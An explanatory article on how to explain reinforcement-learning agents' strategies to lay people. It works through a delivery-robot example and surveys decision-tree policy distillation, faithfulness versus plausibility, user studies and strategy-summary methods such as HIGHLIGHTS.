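# Explaining an autonomous agent's strategy to people without technical training

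## Agents, strategies and lay explanations

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, where each action affects later situations. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs, and language models that search the web, run code or send messages on someone's behalf. Explainable AI research develops ways to make the behaviour of such systems understandable. Part of this research concerns lay people, such as users, patients, managers, judges and citizens, who have no training in machine learning or programming but may have to trust an agent, challenge it or answer for what it did.

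Early systems were fairly easy to explain. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used rules that people had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Many of today's agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of learned numbers. These networks contain no written rule such as "charge before a long trip", so even an engineer with full access can't look the strategy up. Somebody has to extract it and put it into a form that a person without technical training can use.

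### A delivery robot

As an example, a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer and back. Before setting out, it observes its battery charge (1 to 20 units), the distance to the customer (1 to 5 blocks) and whether it is raining. That makes 20 × 5 × 2 = 200 possible situations, or states. Each block uses 1 unit of battery, or 2 in rain. The robot's two possible actions are to go now, or to charge to 20 units and then choose again with the same customer and weather. The run ends when the robot returns to the depot or its battery runs out on the way.

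The designers assign each of these outcomes a number, called a reward. The robot receives 10 for a delivery, −1 for charging and −20 for running flat. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Training produces a policy, the rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, though people can also write a policy by hand. Training is meant to increase the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the robot, γ is 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

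An action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward expected if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot has 10 units of battery and the customer is 4 blocks away. In rain, the round trip needs 16 units. If the robot goes, it reaches the customer with 2 units left, receives a reward of 10, and runs out of power one block into the journey home, for a penalty of 20. Going is therefore worth 10 − 20 = −10. Charging first carries a penalty of 1 but makes the whole trip possible, so it is worth −1 + 10 = 9. On a dry day, the round trip needs only 8 units. Going is then worth 10, while charging is still worth 9 because the robot takes the penalty for power it does not need.

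| Battery 10, distance 4 | Round trip needs | Value of "go" | Value of "charge" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 16 units | −10 | 9 | charge |
| Dry | 8 units | 10 | 9 | go |

The best policy is to go if the battery covers the round trip and to charge otherwise. Under this policy, the robot goes in 120 of the 200 states and charges in the other 80. A full battery covers even the longest wet trip, so one charge is always enough.

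A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one run. For example, the robot charges at battery 10 and distance 4 in rain, then goes at battery 20 with the distance and weather unchanged, and so on until it is home. For a language-model agent, the counterpart is the execution trace, a log of its messages, its calls to outside tools and the results. The strategy is the pattern that a policy produces over many steps, meaning what the agent pursues, avoids and gives up. This robot pursues deliveries, avoids breakdowns, and gives up a point for a charge whenever it needs one to get home.

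### Why a strategy is harder to explain than one classification

Much of explainable AI was developed for classifiers, which sort a single input into a category. For example, a bank's model might classify a loan application as "approve" or "refuse". One can explain a refusal by pointing to the parts of the application that weighed most, or to a change that would have reversed the decision. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that such methods do not carry over directly to agents, because an agent makes a sequence of decisions that depend on its goals and plans as well as its current input.

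The wet trip illustrates this. Charging loses one point immediately but prevents a breakdown several steps later. Going is the bad choice, but it looks like a success at the customer's door because the damage comes a block later. A list of the inputs that mattered (battery, distance, rain) is correct for both actions, but it doesn't tell a lay person what they most need to know, which is what each action leads to.

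People can also ask why an agent acted at different levels. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes to a halt when another vehicle cuts in. Someone might ask why it braked, why its policy is to brake in such cases, or why it prioritizes safety over completing the lane change. Each level is the cause of the one below it, and the designers' intentions are at the top.

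The robot's behavior can be explained at the same levels. It charged because 10 units would not cover a wet round trip. It follows that rule because doing so collects the most reward, given that someone set the penalty for a breakdown at 20. If the penalty were below 1, the best policy on the wet trip would be to deliver the parcel and then break down in the street, since a reward of 10 minus that penalty would be more than 9. A citizen who objects to what a robot does may be objecting to a number that a person chose.

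### What each audience must do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn against trying to serve everybody at once. They point out that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault will not help an end user decide how far to trust the agent. Starting from the task the person has to perform is more useful.

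Customers and passers-by mostly need to predict what the robot will do. They cannot change its policy, but they can change their own plans and sometimes the robot's surroundings. According to *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), such end users tend to ask "why not" questions, and a good answer either corrects their understanding of the agent or shows them what to change around it so that it behaves as they expect. For example, a shopkeeper who learns that a trip uses twice as much battery power in the rain can plug the robot in when the forecast is bad.

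Other people need to contest a decision. A customer whose parcel came late on a dry day can do so only if the explanation names the fact that determined the decision. If the explanation is "rain", the customer can reply that there was none, and someone can check the sensor. A depot manager has to supervise the robot, which mainly means knowing when to step in. Knowing the conditions under which the policy goes wrong helps more with this than seeing any number of typical runs. For instance, a robot that observes only battery, distance and rain cannot detect a road closure that lengthens its way home. Auditors and judges have to check the explanation against independent evidence, sometimes under a legal duty. Gyevnar and Towers distinguish checks before an agent's release from investigations after a fault, and these investigations depend heavily on what the system recorded at the time.

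Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, let 100 people choose their own questions about household robots. The participants saw short videos and written reports of the robots at work and asked 1,893 questions. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned plain details of how the robot had carried out the task, while 12.6% concerned its capabilities and 10.7% how well it had performed. Participants rated questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical situations, and about how it makes sure that it acts correctly, as most important. Why-questions, on which most research concentrates, ranked second from last in importance. Self-described novices asked more often about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or what state the room was in.

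The participants watched clips of about 35 seconds and had nothing at stake, so a person whose own robot had just caused damage might rank "why" higher. Still, the result is a problem for a field that treats "why" as the standard question, because many lay people first need an accurate account of what happened.

Gajcin and Dusparic found that most methods for explaining reinforcement-learning agents are meant for developers or expert users. They place decision trees that imitate an agent in this group, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected one decision. They list summaries of behaviour and comparisons between actions as suitable for everyone. This is their own judgement, and only tests with lay people can show whether it is correct.

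### What people look for when they explain behaviour

Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people explain each other's behavior. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from this research and draws four lessons for AI designers.

His first lesson is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?" and cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that this is often easier to answer than a plain "why", because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases. The right answer therefore depends on the comparison, and a true answer can puzzle someone who has a different comparison in mind. Suppose the robot charges before the wet trip of 4 blocks. Someone who remembers it leaving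 for the same customer yesterday with the same battery level, when it was dry, should hear about the rain. Someone who remembers it leaving in the rain for a customer 2 blocks away should hear about the distance.

Miller's second lesson is that people select a few causes from many. They rarely expect the full set and settle for one or two, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. He also found that causes work better than probabilities in explanations. For example, "The robot charges in 55 of the 100 wet states" is true of the best policy but does not explain what the robot does on this trip. Finally, explanation is social. It is part of a conversation, and a good explainer fits it to what the listener already believes. For example, a manager who knows the round-trip rule only needs to be told that it is raining.

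*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben does not fully accept the first lesson. He doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could deal with contrasts anyway. Even if he is right, there is still a practical reason to use contrastive explanations. A contrast concerns one event, so it is much simpler to produce than an account of everything a model does.

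We also explain human behaviour by its purpose. We say that Mary opened the fridge because she wanted milk, without describing how her muscles moved. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour, namely beliefs, desires and intentions.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They asked 54 people to watch short animations drawn from 14 traffic scenarios and write about one car in four ways: describe its actions, explain why it took them over others to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Half of the writers read that the car was self-driving. Another 382 people then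 rated 986 of the explanations, but not the descriptions of the car's actions.

Raters slightly preferred explanations that gave the car's purpose or what influenced it to those that imagined a change in the scene. Whatever the writer's instructions, the best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions. It made no difference whether the writer was thinking of a human driver or a machine. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained words of purpose such as "waited to" or "in order to".

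Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Celar and Byrne gave people the verdicts of a simple program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Participants were more satisfied by a counterfactual, which says what would have happened if something had been different, than by a statement of the cause. One such counterfactual was "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit". Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a complicated machine such as a self-driving car as an agent with aims, but don't see a simple rule that way. The form of the counterfactual also matters. "Had it been dry, the robot would have gone" changes the situation and leaves out the robot's purpose, whereas "Had it gone, it would have run flat on the way home" changes the action and makes the purpose clear. The writers in the experiment were instructed to produce the first kind.

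Participants from one country rated how satisfying they found explanations of driving, which nearly everyone already understands. The writers inferred the purposes from what they saw, without access to any driving software. The finding therefore shows which wording people like, but not whether a stated purpose is true or helps anyone predict what the car will do. The researchers warn that, after an accident, a company could use such wording to present the crash as the car's own choice and draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

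One remedy is to define words about purpose in measurable terms. Montese uses a definition in which an agent's intention in a given situation is the probability that it will later reach a certain kind of situation and perform a certain action there. An observer can estimate this probability from recorded behaviour without assuming that the machine has a mind. One flaw she notes is that the probability may be high either because the agent's choices favour the outcome or merely because the outcome is easy to reach. She is working on a measure that separates the two.

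### What a method explains, and how

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a robot recharged this morning, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) makes this distinction for agents that make decisions in sequence, and also counts explanations of the task or the training method as global.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A built-in explanation, which researchers call "intrinsic", exists when the policy itself is readable, like the one-sentence rule for the robot, so people read the same policy that the agent runs. An after-the-fact or "post-hoc" explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished agent. Such methods can explain agents that nobody could read otherwise, but someone then has to check that the explanation matches the agent.

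*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, with selection ending in 2024, by what each method explains and how. The methods explain the policy, a sequence of steps or a single action.

| What the method explains | Works | How it does so |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 176 | Policies in readable form, such as decision trees (88); readable descriptions of the task (49); summaries of behaviour (29); visual analysis (10) |
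| A sequence of steps | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6); the moments that mattered most (4); readable descriptions of the task (3) |
| One action | 90 | The features of the situation that mattered (54); the outcomes that the agent can expect (31); a few works combine both |

Explanations based on the features that mattered include saliency maps, as well as LIME and SHAP when researchers apply them to one action. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision. Explanations based on expected outcomes include comparisons of what "go" and "charge" would each lead to.

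Fewer than one in twenty of these works, counted in the middle row, explain a single run from beginning to end. Saulières suspects that this is a habit carried over from research on classifiers, where there is only a single decision or the whole model to explain. The gap is unfortunate for lay people, because an inquiry into why a robot blocked a pavement or a car hit a cyclist will need to explain the whole run. Of the 238 papers in the survey that fall squarely within the field, 55 included a user study.

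### True, convincing and useful explanations

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility because it can have one without the other. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour, while a plausible one sounds convincing, whether or not it is true. Suppose a screen at the depot reads "The robot charged because it avoids driving in the rain." Most people would accept this, but it is false, because the best policy sends the robot out in 45 of the 100 wet states. A printout of every number in a neural network would be faithful, but no lay person could use it.

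A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the agent so that people can read it in the agent's place. Its fidelity is how often it chooses the same action as the agent, though many writers use the word more loosely to mean faithfulness in general. Imagine a surrogate for the delivery robot that ignores the weather and goes whenever the battery is at least twice the distance. It agrees with the best policy in 170 of the 200 states, a fidelity of 85%. The percentage doesn't show that all 30 errors are on wet trips, where a robot that followed the surrogate would deliver the parcel and then run out of battery. Even perfect fidelity wouldn't prove that a surrogate is faithful, because two rules can pick the same actions for different reasons. If it had rained only on cold days so far, a surrogate that used temperature instead of rain could match every recorded choice.

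Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict what the agent will do. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring it by giving people a situation and asking for the agent's next action, or by asking them to pick its overall goal from a list. They prefer these tests to asking people whether they understood, because self-reported understanding can mislead. A prediction score means little without a baseline, since someone who knows nothing about the delivery robot and always answers "go" will be right in 60% of the states. And for an agent that takes thousands of actions, predicting the next one may add very little to a person's understanding of the strategy.

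Language models have made plausible explanations easy to produce. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model which answers questions for a robot without access to its logs may confabulate, giving fluent answers unrelated to what the robot did. They want designers to work out in advance what people will ask and to record what the answers require, such as the history of actions, the state of objects and the limits of the robot's abilities. For the delivery robot, that means logging battery, distance and rain at every choice. Without the rain reading, nobody could tell from the record why the robot recharged when it had 10 units of battery left on Monday but set off for the same address with 10 units on Tuesday.

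## Decision trees as statements of a policy

A decision tree is a branching list of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which names an action. The questions usually compare one observation with a fixed number, as in "Is the battery at 10 units or more?" Every situation leads to exactly one leaf, and so to one action, which makes the tree a policy.

Here is a small tree for the delivery robot:

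- Is the customer at most 2 blocks away?
  - If yes, go with 4 or more units of battery, otherwise charge.
  - If no, go with 10 or more units, otherwise charge.

To find the agent's decision in a particular situation, a person starts at the top of the tree and follows the answers. With 10 units of battery and a customer 4 blocks away, the path is "more than 2 blocks, at least 10 units, go". This path is enough to explain that decision, though explaining the policy takes the whole tree. Some systems use a language model to put the path into ordinary sentences.

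This tree is wrong about the trip when it is raining, because the best policy then is to charge. A tree small enough to read will often be wrong somewhere, and much of the research is about where the errors occur and how serious they are.

Engineers can replace the agent's neural network with a decision tree, so that people read the exact policy the agent runs. They can also keep the network running the agent and use the tree as a surrogate, but then the tree is informative only where the two agree. Most of the methods below aim at replacement. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judge the trees by performance because they intend to deploy them instead of the networks.

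### VIPER, step by step

A common way to get a tree is to copy an agent that already works. The simplest method is to record the agent's decisions and fit a tree to them, but the recordings cover only situations the agent gets into. A careful driver never drifts onto the verge, so recordings of careful driving contain no examples of steering back. A copy that makes one small mistake soon meets situations it has no data for. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made about 40,000 small copies of trained agents, and many of the copies were trees. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, copies fitted only to the agent's runs did worse than copies also fitted to situations from their own runs.

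Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that deals with this problem and also takes account of what each mistake would cost. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it meets. In the first round this is the trained agent, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. For each situation, look up the action that the trained agent would choose, and add the pair to a growing collection.
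3. Give each situation s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of carrying on as the trained agent would and min Q(s, a) is the lowest action value available there.
4. Draw a new sample from the collection in proportion to these weights and fit a tree to it.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new tree. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that tested best.

Step 4 uses CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART finds the question that best separates the actions in the data, divides the data by the answer, and repeats this on each part. It never changes an earlier question, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a less promising question.

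When the robot has 10 units of battery and the customer is 4 blocks away, the weight is 9 − (−10) = 19 in rain and 10 − 9 = 1 in dry weather, so the rainy case will appear about 19 times as often in the sample. If the battery is too low to reach the customer, going is worth −20 and the weight is 29. The robot should charge in only 80 of its 200 states, but those 80 account for 94% of the total weight.

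Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, giving the tree a few positions and speeds as input instead of a picture. VIPER produced a tree that got a perfect score with 769 nodes, counting both questions and leaves. DAgger, the older method VIPER builds on, leaves out the weights and needed 7,967 nodes to get the same score. Another VIPER tree, with 31 nodes, scored perfectly over 50 games of a simplified Pong, but formal verification found a starting position from which it could lose.

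The benefit of the weights is in dispute. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees of a given size did about equally well with or without the weights. One explanation they offer is that their trained agent did not supply good action values. Some training methods produce only the probability of each action, in which case VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability. This reflects how likely the agent is to choose an action, which may be a poor guide to how much a mistake would lower its score.

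VIPER's performance guarantee also does not cover decision trees. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a copy's return falls short of the agent's by at most Tε plus a nearly constant term, where T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the average weighted error in training. But the proof requires a learner whose error is convex, or bowl-shaped, which is not true of trees. For trees, the method is therefore a heuristic, and a later tree can be worse than an earlier one.

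Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to teams of agents. Their simpler version fits a separate tree for each agent and treats the other agents as part of the surroundings, which works poorly when the agents have to coordinate. Their other version, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and uses the unfinished trees to predict what the other agents will do. Its teams coordinated better in three simulated environments. To keep the trees readable, they allowed at most six levels of questions, which still permits up to 63 questions per agent.

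### Agreement and the cost of errors

The small robot tree above, with battery thresholds of 4 and 10, chooses the same action as the best policy in 170 of the 200 states. No other thresholds would match the best policy more often if the tree kept its first question, about distance. In 8 of the other 30 states, a robot that followed the tree would charge unnecessarily and lose 1 point. In the remaining 22, all wet, it would deliver the parcel but run out of battery on the way home, losing 19 points each time.

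Raising the thresholds to 8 and 20 gives a very different result:

| Thresholds | States in agreement | Needless charges | Robot runs flat | Points lost over all 200 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 170 (85%) | 8 | 22 | 426 |
| 8 and 20 | 138 (69%) | 62 | 0 | 62 |

The tree with thresholds of 8 and 20 has much lower fidelity than the tree with thresholds of 4 and 10, but it loses about a seventh as many points. A learner that counted every disagreement equally would produce the 4 and 10 tree, while one that used VIPER's weights would produce the 8 and 20 tree.

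Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that how often a copy agrees with the original policy can be a poor guide to how well it performs. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward lies through a side exit near the left end, and a reward almost as large lies at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and turn off at the exit. A copy that always walks left matches this policy at every step but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right differs from the policy at nearly every step but earns almost the full reward.

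They also prove an exact rule for such cases. The copy's total shortfall in return equals the expected sum of the differences at each step of its own run, where each difference is the value of continuing as the trained agent would minus the value of the action the copy takes. The copy can therefore disagree with the agent at any number of steps without losing return, provided its actions are worth just as much.

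Which robot tree is better depends on whether it replaces the policy or describes it. The tree with thresholds of 8 and 20 is safer as a replacement and loses at most a point per trip. It is misleading as a description, because a customer 3 blocks away who read it on a dry day would expect a robot with 19 units to charge first, when the robot would leave at once. People who need to predict an agent are better served by a tree that closely matches its policy, as long as they also know where the two differ. For the robot, a useful warning would be "this chart is unreliable in rain".

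### What the questions are about

The tree with thresholds of 4 and 10 does not include rain, so a reader might conclude that the weather makes no difference. Rain is missing because the tree is limited to two levels of questions, and distance separates the actions better. A tree of the same size that began with a question about rain could match the best policy in at most 164 states.

More questions would fix this, but a tree that reproduces the policy exactly from battery, distance and rain needs at least 19, because each of the ten combinations of distance and weather has its own battery threshold. If the tree can use spare energy, meaning the battery charge minus the charge needed for the round trip, it needs only the question "Is spare energy zero or more?" The agent goes if the answer is yes and charges if it is no. This tree matches the policy in all 200 states, and most people could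 remember it.

INTERPRETER, a method from Kohler and colleagues (2024), applies this idea automatically. Its questions can use single observations or the difference between any two, such as a player's current position and its position a moment earlier. On Atari games, trees limited to single observations performed far worse than the neural networks. With differences allowed, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games. INTERPRETER could find the robot's one-question tree if the cost of the round trip were among the observations, but not from distance and rain alone, because it can combine observations only by subtracting one from another.

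Automatic subtraction can also produce meaningless questions. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The tree matched the expert's actions every time (100% fidelity), but it contains questions such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. A farmer could follow the original calendar but would struggle to recognize it in the tree.

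When the questions in a tree are meaningful to people, they can notice that an agent has learned the wrong thing. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle is 99.9% correlated with the height of the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the opponent instead of the ball. Kohler and colleagues found that one of the six questions in their Pong tree used the opponent's height. They replaced it with the height of the ball, and the tree then also played well against an opponent that stood still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent collected divers but rarely brought them to the surface, because the game gave no reward for it. With one extra line at the top of the tree, the agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

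A decision tree can only test features that somebody has chosen to list. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no tree built from it can make the submarine surface when oxygen runs low. The equivalent gap for the delivery robot is the road closure it can't observe.

### Trees learned directly from reward

A small tree made to imitate a complicated agent may also use its few questions on details that earn no reward (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025, *SPOT*). The alternative is to search for the small tree that earns the most reward.

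Such a search is difficult because trees change abruptly. Moving a threshold from 10 to 11 has no effect in most situations and reverses the action in a few, so trees can't be trained by the gradual adjustments that work for neural networks. Differentiable trees avoid this problem by using soft questions during training, each of which sends a situation x down the left branch with probability σ(α(w·x + b)). Here w holds a weight for each observation, b sets the threshold, α sets how sharp the question is, and σ turns any number into a probability. A battery just above the threshold might then lead to "go" 70% of the time, and a full battery nearly always. After training, the designers harden each question by keeping only the observation with the largest weight.

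Researchers can train soft trees directly for reward, but Xiong and colleagues note that this does not guarantee the best possible tree. Hardening the tree adds a further risk because the version people read is not exactly the one that was trained, so researchers have to test its performance again.

Soft questions are also useful for copying a network into a tree. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, used them to copy one that controls a heat pump based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. In earlier soft trees, every branch was the same length. Theirs adds each new question at the leaf where the tree differs most from the network, so easy decisions keep short paths. They compared trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions on two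 weeks of held-out data. Once the trees had enough questions, those with uneven branches came closer to the network's reward than even-branched trees of the same size.

Exact search offers stronger guarantees. OMDT, a 2023 method, writes the whole problem, including how each action leads to the next situation, as one large optimization problem. If the solver finishes, it returns the best tree of the permitted size. Solving it can take hours, even for noughts and crosses. SPOT works in rounds. In each round, it estimates how much each situation is worth under the current tree and how often the tree leads there, then finds the best tree for those estimates.

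SPOT's search within a round can find the best tree for the current estimates, but the proof that the rounds lead to the best policy applies only if a tree of the permitted size can express that policy. No two-level tree on battery, distance and rain can express the robot's best policy. Both methods also require the probability of every outcome of every action, whereas VIPER only requires running the agent and looking up its choices.

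Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 situations, allowing three levels of questions and an hour of computing. SPOT earned more than OMDT on five problems and less on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better than OMDT on five, the same on one and worse on three. One of the wins was very large, but on these figures neither method is reliably better.

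In the robot example, a search for return would prefer a tree that begins with rain to both trees in the table above. Under this tree, the robot goes with 10 or more units on dry days and only with 20 in rain. It never runs flat, and the tree loses 60 points over the 200 states. The tree agrees with the best policy in only 140 of those states, but it shows the reader that rain matters.

Even when a decision tree is small, people can easily read into it a purpose that its questions do not support. One of SPOT's trees uses eight rules to control a tiger chasing an antelope in all 625 situations on a grid of 25 squares. Xiong and colleagues describe part of the tree as a pursuit strategy in which the tiger moves up when it is below its prey. But the rule they cite checks only whether the tiger is in the lower part of the grid, so the tiger would also move up, away from the antelope, if the antelope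 were beneath it.

### Size and performance

The published trees vary enormously in size. The table counts questions only, and a tree always has one more leaf than it has questions.

| Work | Task | Questions | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 384 | Perfect score, like the network |
| Bastani and colleagues | Simulated running robot | 4,878 | 4,014 points (network: 4,189) |
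| Xiong and colleagues | Tiger and antelope | 7 | No network for comparison |
| Van Puyvelde and colleagues | Heat pump | 3 to 31 | Near the network's with enough questions |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Power grid | 99 | Better than the network |
| Ringer and Tokic | Simulated walking robot | Up to 1,023 | 1,815 points (network: 3,917) |

The power-grid tree comes from *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* by Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026). They trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by switching connections at its substations, with 219 actions to choose from. They fitted a tree to the network's choices in situations where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, so some decisions take 18 questions. Its choice was the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and among the network's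 top three in 99.9%.

Despite the disagreements, the tree ran the grid better than the network. It kept the grid going to the end in 59 of 100 simulated three-week periods, against 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and still chose somewhat at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same situation. Agreement with the network was a poor guide to performance here, since they also fitted a "forest" of 100 trees that vote on each action, and it agreed with the network in only 63.3% of situations but also completed 59 periods.

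A more serious problem is that someone who uses the tree to explain why the network switched a line might give the wrong reason, even when both chose the same action. In tests of which observations each policy depended on, the network relied mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mostly on which parts of the grid were connected. Such tests can be unreliable when observations are related, as these probably are. The mismatch would not matter if the tree itself controlled the grid, and its questions about connections may suit engineers, who think about switching in those terms. Safety would still need separate checks, because in one run the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

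Pruning, or cutting branches from a finished tree, also reduces its size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their method counts how often the agent reaches each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts, and runs the agent again. If the reward drops too far, it restores those parts and tries a smaller batch. The check is needed because some rarely used branches turned out to be crucial. For example, the robot might face a wet trip of 5 blocks only once a year, but without the branch for it, the robot could break down on that trip.

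For balancing a pole on a cart, the method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. On the harder task of landing a spacecraft, the full tree of 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the network's reward, one with 116 leaves earned 52%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Smaller trees can evidently outperform larger ones, though scores varied so much between runs that the exact order means little. Ringer and Tokic record every cut and its effect on reward, so a reviewer could see what was lost in simplifying the tree.

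These results suggest that readable policies need not perform badly, but that the task limits how well they can do. A tree of 31 questions may be enough for a heat pump, but a walking robot has many joints to coordinate, and even a tree of a thousand questions earned less than half of the network's reward.

### Measuring readability without people

Most of these studies assume that a small tree is readable without testing it on readers. Kohler and colleagues (2025) try to improve on simple counts by separating the task of working out one action from that of reading the whole policy. These tasks differ greatly for a tree, because each decision follows only one path. The exact robot tree has 19 questions, but any single decision needs at most five of them.

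Kohler and colleagues measure the first task by how long a computer takes to choose an action and the second by the size of the program in bytes. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy, writing it out as step-by-step code with no shortcuts. Without unfolding, a neural network could look simple because one short command performs thousands of multiplications, and policies of very different sizes received nearly the same score.

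Policies often ranked differently on the two measures. Trees took less time per decision than small neural networks, but some networks took up less space. No type of policy was best for every task. A small network offered the best balance of reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. The number of observations had the most effect on how readable a good policy could be, and none of the simple policies could master Seaquest, which has 180 observations.

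These measures are easy to compute and consistent, and they match earlier findings that people understand trees more easily than equations. But a computer processes "nitrogen minus days since planting" as quickly as "spare energy", even though people may find the second easier to understand. The measures also ignore what the reader already knows, so they can rule out a policy that is far too long but can't show that a short one makes sense to anybody. Researchers have to test that with people, as they did in an experiment comparing trees, text and programs.

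### What lay people said about trees

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical training in AI. They showed the participants cards with twelve kinds of information about an AI system, including a decision tree, and asked which would help in four situations: pricing a house, checking the risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to identify birds.

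Some participants liked the tree because it showed how the system reached its answer, and one called it "the most logical one". Others found it confusing, even though it had only two features and two layers of questions. Several said it would be hard to use with other people. One participant who found the tree logical still would not show it to family, because "that's just weird".

Participants tended to look for the branch that matched their own case, such as their own house, and then check nearby branches to see what would change the result. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend showing a trimmed tree first, highlighting the user's own path and adding detail on request. For the delivery robot, a customer's screen could show "raining, 4 blocks, 10 units: charge" and hide the other branches until the customer asks to see them.

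The participants judged sample cards for single predictions, and nobody tested whether they could use a tree to work out the right answer. An agent's tree is probably harder to use, because a person has to go through it again at every step and imagine how each action changes the next situation. Still, if two layers of questions confuse some people, the 18-level power-grid tree is clearly meant for specialists.

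Even a correct tree that people can read may leave the strategy unclear. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) covers agents that have a small memory and can act differently in situations that look the same. One example is a mouse in a maze that sees only the walls around it. Each memory state has one tree for choosing actions and another for deciding when to switch to a different memory state. The trees reproduced the policies exactly, and the researchers could easily turn them into English sentences. In one case, the sentences described the agent as moving first south, then at some point east, then north, then west, but the researchers still had to work out for themselves that it was going in circles.

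## Summaries of a whole strategy

In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) proposed giving people a short summary of what an agent does in carefully chosen situations, to study before it acts for them. People could then judge the agent without a statement of its rules, much as a football scout can judge a player from a reel of clips. In *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019), they gave the example of a medical agent, whose summary would show a range of patients and the treatment each would get.

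Some researchers want a summary of an agent's strategy to be short, suit the user's purpose, cover the situations users care about, and indicate how likely each situation is. They expect video to work better for physical agents such as home robots, and text for something like an investment adviser.

### Clips of important moments

Simply watching an agent can waste a lot of time, since a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote an algorithm that looks for the moments when the choice of action matters most. It gives each situation s an importance score:

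I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the best and worst action values. For the delivery robot it equals the weight that VIPER uses, so the trip of 4 blocks with 10 units of battery scores 19 in rain and 1 in dry weather. The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, then builds a summary of fixed size:

1. Run the agent in simulation and score each situation it meets.
2. Add the situation if the summary still has room. If it is full, add the situation only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one there, and drop that one.
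3. Save the steps just before and after the situation, so that viewers see a clip instead of a single frame.
4. Skip a number of steps to keep clips from overlapping, then carry on.

For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

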